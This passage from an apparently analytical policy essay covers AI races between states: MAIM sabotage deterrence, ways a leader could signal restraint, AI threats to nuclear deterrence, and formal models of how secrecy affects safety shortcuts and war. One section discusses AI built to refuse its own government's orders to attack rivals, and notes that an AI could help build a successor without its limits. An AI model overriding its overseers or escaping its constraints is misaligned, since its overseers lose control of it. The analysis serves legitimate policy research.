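| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
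| China responds with sabotage or attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, but each is one researcher's guess. If each were ten points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, 39 percent. The third claim also affects the second, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

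The table helps show where people disagree. China might not expect to lose its power if it thinks it can catch up quickly or steal the leading model. It might also expect to lose its power and still be unwilling to attack American soil. Delaney thinks Russia could have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has little hope of competing in AI. He also separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the claim that it should. Someone who wants MAIM to work might leave data centers somewhat open to foreign spies, while someone who wants the United States to win the race would fortify them.

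Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer Arnold, Abecassis and other critics, including Delaney in an earlier article. They mainly reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. States already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks. Inspections and an agreed ladder of responses would at least make a panicked attack less likely.

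They argue that a threat can deter even when its red lines are vague. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also say MAIM can be useful without stopping a project, because a state that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection and may avoid the riskiest methods. If it fortifies everything and refuses to talk, its rivals can infer something about its intentions.

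The first reply is convincing but incomplete. The incentive to attack did not originate with MAIM, and MAIM's critics have not shown how to remove it. But an explicit threat against visible projects gives states a new reason to hide theirs, which may reduce the visibility that the threat depends on. The evidence about vague threats is also weak, since rivals could have other reasons to avoid a highly destructive cyberattack.

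Secret sabotage is also a weak warning because the target may mistake it for an accident. Training a large model often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for an attack, but engineers who blame a bug will fix it and carry on. American interference with North Korean missiles, if it happened, had the same weakness.

### The choice facing a leading state

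A state that displays a large AI lead may persuade its rivals that their position will worsen if they wait. It also shows them which companies and data centers to attack. Delaney notes that if the United States expects China to attack and expects to back down itself, its best strategy may be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

Hiding the lead avoids the risk of provoking a preventive attack only while the secret lasts. If a rival has a 5 percent chance of discovering a hidden project each month, the project has about a 74 percent chance of staying secret for six months, but only about 29 percent for two years. Secrecy is therefore more tempting for a short final push than for a long program, but the final push is also when a rival would be most alarmed to discover the project.

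A late discovery leaves the rival with worse options. If it learns about a project two years before completion, it can protest, bargain or prepare a cyberattack. If it learns two weeks before, it may not have time to hack the right network, but it could still launch missiles. Discovering a hidden project would also make the leader's other assurances hard to believe. And the rival may become suspicious even when there is nothing to find, as the United States did with Iraq.

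Secrecy also hides information that might keep rivals calm. A government has less reason to take drastic action if it can see that its rival's best system still makes basic mistakes, or that its own system is only a few months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily fortified race would invite panic.

The leading state can probably best avoid a preventive attack by letting rivals see enough to rule out an imminent bid for dominance, without boasting about its lead. American companies already reveal a good deal, whatever the government prefers. But openness reassures rivals only if the leader is not making such a bid. A state close to a decisive advantage would have to persuade its rivals that it will not use the advantage against them, because honesty about its capabilities would not calm them.

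### How a leader could promise restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss the possibility that the United States could reassure its rivals, saying that Russia, for example, would take no comfort in American assurances. Patell and Guest (2026) examine that possibility more carefully in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made doing so easy. They call such a threat "trampling".

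They start with the four kinds of costly signal that CSET applied to AI. The four differ in when the state bears the cost and whether its later behavior changes that cost.

| | The cost is the same whatever the state does later | The cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **The state pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **The state pays later** | Installment costs | Tying hands |

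Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of peaceful intent here. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, since it can dominate everyone afterward, so it will gladly accept the same costs and wait.

Tying hands, such as by making a public promise, is better in principle because a government suffers a penalty if it breaks its word. That penalty has to be larger than the gain from domination. If an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating a rival and lose 30 in reputation, it still comes out 70 ahead, but a penalty of 120 would stop it. In Patell and Guest's basic model, peaceful and aggressive governments both make the promise, so the rival can't use it to tell which kind it faces. The promise protects the rival only if the penalty is large enough to restrain either kind.

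They find one exception. An aggressive government might fear leaving its advantage unused more than it fears a war now, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up. If it expects to lose enough by waiting, it will refuse to bind itself, and the refusal will reveal that it is aggressive.

Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be such a large penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominates the world has less to fear from foreign disapproval. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a much stronger and richer country. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government makes the promise sincerely but its aims may later change, either because elections bring in new leaders or because the same leaders want more once they have the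 power to take it.

Reducible costs could create a more concrete penalty for attacking a rival. For example, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But a United States strong enough to overpower China might also be able to retake the chips by force. Washington is also very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

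A stronger but more speculative option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes trampling impossible or nearly so. Developers could try to build AI that lacks the most dangerous abilities, or that refuses to use them against other countries even when its own government gives the order. This runs into several difficulties:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably.
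- Rivals would have to check every known system and also make sure that no secret ones existed.
- An AI that only did ordinary science could still invent something that others turned into a weapon.
- It could also help to build a successor without the same limits.

Some nearer-term measures are more practical but weaker. Congress could demand a larger say before any first strike, or the Pentagon could stop using its most restrictive form of secrecy for weapons that AI helped to invent. Such steps can backfire, because new rules for AI-designed weapons might alarm China, rather than reassure it, by suggesting that the weapons are on the way.

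Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy the Chinese state. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States destroyed it and 15 if it launched a preventive attack. China will attack if it thinks the chance of being destroyed is above 15 percent. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance that the United States would use it to destroy China is below 15 percent. If it thinks the United States has only a 25 percent chance of gaining the advantage, it can hold back even if it puts the chance of such use as high as 60 percent.

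A boastful display of strength makes reassurance harder. If it raised China's estimate of American success from 25 to 75 percent, China could tolerate only a 20 percent chance of abuse. The United States would then need to be far more convincing about its intentions. The Pentagon's talk in 2026 of a race in which "speed wins", and its new Super Intelligence Office, did little to demonstrate American strength or to reassure China about American intentions.

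Uncertainty calms rivals in this example, although it helped to cause the Iraq war. The effect depends on what rivals would otherwise believe. Uncertainty protects a state that is close to dominance, because full knowledge would alarm its rivals, but it endangers a state that isn't close, whose rivals would be reassured if they knew the truth.

### AI that could find or disable nuclear forces

The clearest route to a decisive advantage would be an AI system that let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons before it could launch them. Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that enough would survive a first strike to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems that locate every mobile launcher and create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide. Better missile defenses could then stop any missiles that survived.

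Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%. A country with a lead in AI could then build enough sensors, missiles and other equipment to make a disarming strike realistic, and a country with weaker AI could not build countermeasures in time.

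Powell's theory shows why even partial progress toward a disarming weapon is dangerous. Suppose each side has a 65 percent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 35 percent chance if the other side does. If war destroys only a fifth of a prize worth 100, striking first is worth 0.65 × 80 = 52 to each side. No division of 100 can give both sides 52. A disarming weapon makes this problem worse because it increases the reward for striking first and could make the war less destructive for the attacker.

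The skeptics think such a weapon is much harder to build than it sounds. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear forces. Suppose the rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average two will survive, and the chance that none does is only about 13 percent. This assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A single blow that disabled the whole command system would be more effective. A hidden cyberattack might do this, but Delaney points out that states can keep their command systems disconnected from outside networks. He expects that dozens of warheads could survive even an attack planned by a superintelligence.

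AI can also help hide weapons. An analysis published by the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a long contest between hiders and finders, in which each side responds to the other's advances. Underwater drones could imitate the sound and other traces of a nuclear submarine, and AI could insert false images into a satellite feed. According to the analysis, any lead in this contest would probably be short and hard to measure while it lasts.

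The skeptics have the better argument about whether a disarming strike would work, but their argument is weaker on whether rivals would feel safe. Even a small chance that the United States could destroy every Chinese missile is enough for a Chinese planner to justify building more of them.

A US announcement that AI could find China's submarines would add little deterrence, because the United States can already threaten China with nuclear retaliation. China would also learn that its own retaliation might fail. It could respond with decoys and quieter submarines, but also with more warheads or plans to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack. Or it might give lower-ranking officers or machines the authority to fire, as vulnerable players in the *Hacking Nuclear Stability* wargames were inclined to do.

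Some governments have already moved in this direction. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system that would pass launch authority to subordinates if a nuclear strike cut off the country's leaders. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command of nuclear forces. These policies predate any AI that can find submarines, but they show how governments respond when they doubt their weapons would survive an attack.

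A rival is more likely to respond with a larger arsenal and a faster launch policy than with a deliberate nuclear attack. Striking first at a country that still has hundreds of warheads would be close to suicide, and adding missiles doesn't carry that risk. But a force ready to fire within minutes is more likely to fire by mistake, perhaps because of a false alarm like the one a training tape once caused in the American warning system.

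The United States advertised its tracking of Soviet submarines in the 1980s, and no war followed. This offers only limited support for doing the same with AI, because the Soviets also had large land-based missile forces, so the tracking did not threaten to disarm them completely. A country with fewer weapons, or one that feared AI could find its land-based missiles too, would have more reason to panic. The Modern War Institute analysis advises American officials to avoid sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, since such claims could speed up a nuclear competition with both Russia and China that the United States may no longer be able to afford to win.

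## How secrecy and disclosure affect racing, safety and war

A rival that sees that it is behind in AI will probably try to catch up before it considers a preventive attack, and one way to catch up is to skip safety work. Whether it takes that risk depends partly on what it knows about the leader. Several researchers have built formal models that specify what each competitor knows and work out what a rational one would do. They disagree about whether openness makes a race safer, mostly because they assume different things about how competitors win.

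### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

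The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, each team knows every team's capability. The differences are easiest to see with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2.

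With no information, each team thinks it has an even chance of winning. If both plan to be completely safe, and one then considers cutting its safety level by 0.1, the cut would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, which adds about 0.05 to its expected payoff. But the team would then have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it won, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. It gains nothing from the cut, so both teams stay safe and there is no disaster.

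With private information, each team in this example chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.25. It has only a 25 percent chance of being the stronger team, and its lack of precautions matters only if it wins, so it has little to lose by taking risks. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 33 percent.

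With public information, the leader has to stop its rival from overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it would rather take that chance of success than let the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, so that the rival would have to give up all precautions to win. The probability of disaster is then 80 percent.

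A leader that is ahead by at least 1 can take every safety precaution and still win, because its rival can't catch up by skipping them. But the gap is smaller than that in three-quarters of cases. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is 42 percent.

The same formulas give different rankings for other races between two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
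|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Private information is dangerous when both teams are weak, because the winner will have taken risks, while public information is dangerous when the teams are close in skill. Private information is safer when *µ* is large, because skill then matters more than risk-taking and two teams are more likely to be close in skill than to both be weak. In the last row, public information is safer because skill matters little and the teams are only moderately hostile.

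The no-information condition, in which no competitor knows anyone's capability, including its own, is always the safest. It is hard to turn into a policy because a government can hide its capability from rivals but not easily from itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Governments today mostly have to choose between keeping their capability private and making it public.

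### How luck changes the result

In *Racing to the Precipice*, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but allow for luck. Two states choose their safety levels, and each state's performance, *k*, is again its capability minus its safety level. State 1's chance of winning is

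1 / (1 + exp[−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)]),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52 percent chance of winning. If *m* is 6, the same lead gives it about 65 percent. As *m* grows without limit, any lead becomes certain to win, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

In both models, states are at least as safe when they don't know even their own capability as when each knows only its own. In both, public information is also more dangerous than private information when enmity is high and the race is very decisive. The models differ for less decisive races, where Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information becomes safer than private information, even between bitter rivals. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, this happens when *m* falls below about 6.

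Cutting corners on safety gives a state less advantage when luck matters more. Two states that know they are closely matched can then both be more careful. When states don't know each other's capabilities, weak states still have little to lose by taking risks, so safety improves more slowly.

This suggests that rivals should be open early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more secretive near the end. A leading AI state would find this advice hard to follow, because it would have to know how close it was to the end, and secrecy at that stage could provoke a preventive attack if a rival discovered it.

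Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite program as urgent. The launch showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, so the United States sped up and launched its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race. Both cases fit the theory, but South Africa's neighbors could hardly have joined a nuclear race even if they had known.

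Researchers also disagree about whether a large, visible lead discourages a rival from taking risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile state that is behind won't use a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize this research as showing that a larger gap makes a race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. A desperate state may use a technology before it is safe because it has no other way to compete.

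All these models assume that rivals understand the race in the same way. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that they may not, and that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. If a government publishes its capabilities to calm a rival, the rival may see them as a threat.

### Seeing whether a rival slows down

In the models above, each side chooses its safety level once. In a longer race, rivals can watch each other and respond, so information can also help them cooperate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a company at full speed. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

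Each company earns more if it is ahead, but both may agree to go no faster than safety research if each expects that cheating would make the other start racing immediately. Hidden models weaken that threat. If a company can keep a new model secret for six months, and safety research advances at half the companies' full speed, a company that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

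The effect of the delay depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, the companies race even when the delay is short.
- If it is moderate, they can cooperate only when the delay is below a certain limit.
- If it is high enough, they can cooperate however long the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking research inside the companies. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the two countries would first need an evaluator they both trust.

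Increasing transparency can make it harder for competitors to stop racing early, although increasing it further can make it easier. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in a race where a company that stops can never start again, and its rival learns of the decision after a delay. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to notice in time that it has stopped. But if the companies trust each other only moderately, a shorter delay can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

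Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to what they see a competitor do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. This makes the threat of retaliation that supports cooperation more believable, but it also suggests that one reckless decision could set off others.

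### How secret arming creates the uncertainty that leads to war

The racing models concern accidents, but secrecy can also lead to war. Fearon started with states that already had private information and asked why they might fail to reach a settlement. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) examines where that private information comes from. In its model, two states begin with no secrets. Each chooses how much to invest in its military, then they bargain, and they fight if bargaining fails. The model shows that the states have reasons to keep each other guessing about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

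In a hypothetical example, A and B are bargaining over 100, and B can secretly arm at a cost of 10. In a war, an armed B would get 50 and A would get 30, while an unarmed B would get at most 20. A makes a single offer.

If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 50, but B could then save the 10 by not arming. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would offer 20, and B would do better to arm and fight for 50. In equilibrium, B therefore arms unpredictably, 60 percent of the time, and A offers 50 two-thirds of the time and 20 otherwise. War breaks out when an armed B receives the low offer, which happens in 20 percent of crises.

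If A could see B's weapons, B would always arm and A would always offer 50. Openness prevents war in this example, but it leads to more arming.

This means that two governments could start with equal AI programs and full knowledge of each other and still become dangerously uncertain, simply because each can work in secret. It also means that secrecy could make an accident less likely but a war more likely. A government can't use Armstrong and colleagues' model to weigh these risks against each other, because the model doesn't include war.

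### Safety warnings that speed up rivals

A company that finds a dangerous capability may want to warn people who could be harmed by it, but competitors can infer from the warning that the company has made progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this problem with two AI laboratories, A and B. Laboratory A privately learns how advanced its research is and whether it has found evidence of a dangerous capability. If it has, it can publish a verified warning or stay silent. The warning helps outsiders defend themselves but does not directly reveal A's progress. Laboratory B then decides whether to speed up its own research.

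A warning from A makes B think A is more likely to be advanced, because advanced laboratories are more likely to find dangerous capabilities. In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and B gains by speeding up if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above 60 percent. If every laboratory had to publish its findings, a warning would therefore always make B speed up.

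When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often, because they have more to lose if B catches up. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others. A warning is then weaker evidence of progress, and B speeds up only 61 percent of the time. If B always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

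Each warning in this example lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, because outsiders improve their defenses. If B speeds up in response, the probability rises by 4 points. With the moderate reward, B speeds up only some of the time, so a warning reduces the risk by about 0.6 points on average. With a larger reward, more laboratories publish warnings but B always speeds up, so each warning adds 1 point to the risk.

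Ding finds that a confidential way to warn defenders can help even if it reaches fewer of them. When laboratories can choose between a public and a confidential warning, B speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. These results assume that B never learns of the confidential warnings.

The model also assumes that B still has a chance to catch up. If A's lead were too large, news of its progress would discourage B from trying. Ding shows that voluntary warnings make accidents less likely overall if a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would not publish a warning that did more harm than good.

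Ding uses the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview as a motivating example but acknowledges that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The case of 360 is no stronger evidence that a warning speeds up rivals, because 360 was already working on its own tool.

Ding groups *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (2026), by Biais, Landier and Vives, with work by Fudenberg and Koh and by Emery-Xu and colleagues on how limits to what rivals can observe affect risk-taking and restraint. In that research the limits are fixed in advance, whereas in Ding's model the laboratory decides what its rival will see.

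### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is a good test of these models because it began partly out of fear of a rival that turned out to be far behind. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. German scientists continued a small research program and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

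American officials did not know this. The Manhattan Project eventually employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

This fits the prediction that a state will race harder if it fears it is behind and doesn't know its rival's position. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race also became more decisive as scientists learned more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when a bomb might be ready, and the government greatly increased its spending.

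The evidence that the Americans sacrificed safety is weaker. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. They did so and found that this was very unlikely, though some of them stayed worried until the first test. The Americans responded to the German threat mainly by spending more money. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues include this response in their models, where each competitor's capability is fixed before the race begins.

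Better information about Germany might have prevented the American atomic bomb project in 1939, but such information did not stop the project later. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg indicating that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterward, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then it had spent most of the money, it was still fighting Japan, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union.

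German leaders made the opposite mistake because they did not know how large the American program was. If both governments had published everything in 1942, the Americans would have learned that they had little to fear, but the Germans might have decided to work much harder.

### Three things a rival can learn from a disclosure

If the Americans had published all their atomic bomb research in 1942, the Germans would have learned that a bomb could be built during the war, how to build one, and how far ahead the Americans were. Each kind of knowledge affects a race differently.

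Learning that something is possible matters most to a rival that doubts it. When German physicists held in England heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe that the Americans had built an atomic bomb. If they had known in 1942 that a bomb could be built, they could have made a stronger case for funding. Silence can also reveal that something is possible. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb program.

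A rumor can also prompt a rival to start work. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing that someone else might have made a breakthrough. But rivals learn little from news of an advance they already expect. Leading AI companies in the United States and China all expect models to keep getting better at finding software flaws, so another announcement of such progress will hardly change their plans.

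Learning how a technology works can save a rival years of effort, even if the rival already believed it was possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. Secrecy about methods may also have slowed the Germans. In 1940 American scientists withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. A German experiment wrongly suggested that graphite would not work, and Germany relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the mistaken experiment mattered.

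A leading country can also reduce racing by sharing technical knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. These discoveries help the rival but are less dangerous than the technology it gives up.

Learning how far ahead a rival is can change how hard a state works without making it any more capable. During the missile gap, Soviet exaggeration gave the United States a reason to build more missiles but no technical help in building them. An accurate estimate can reduce a state's effort if it shows that a feared rival is weak, but it can also make two close competitors more reckless.

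Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study only knowledge of a rival's capability, and in their models this knowledge does not make a team more capable. Their finding that public information is sometimes safer therefore gives a government a reason to consider revealing roughly how advanced its AI is, but not to publish its algorithms or model weights.
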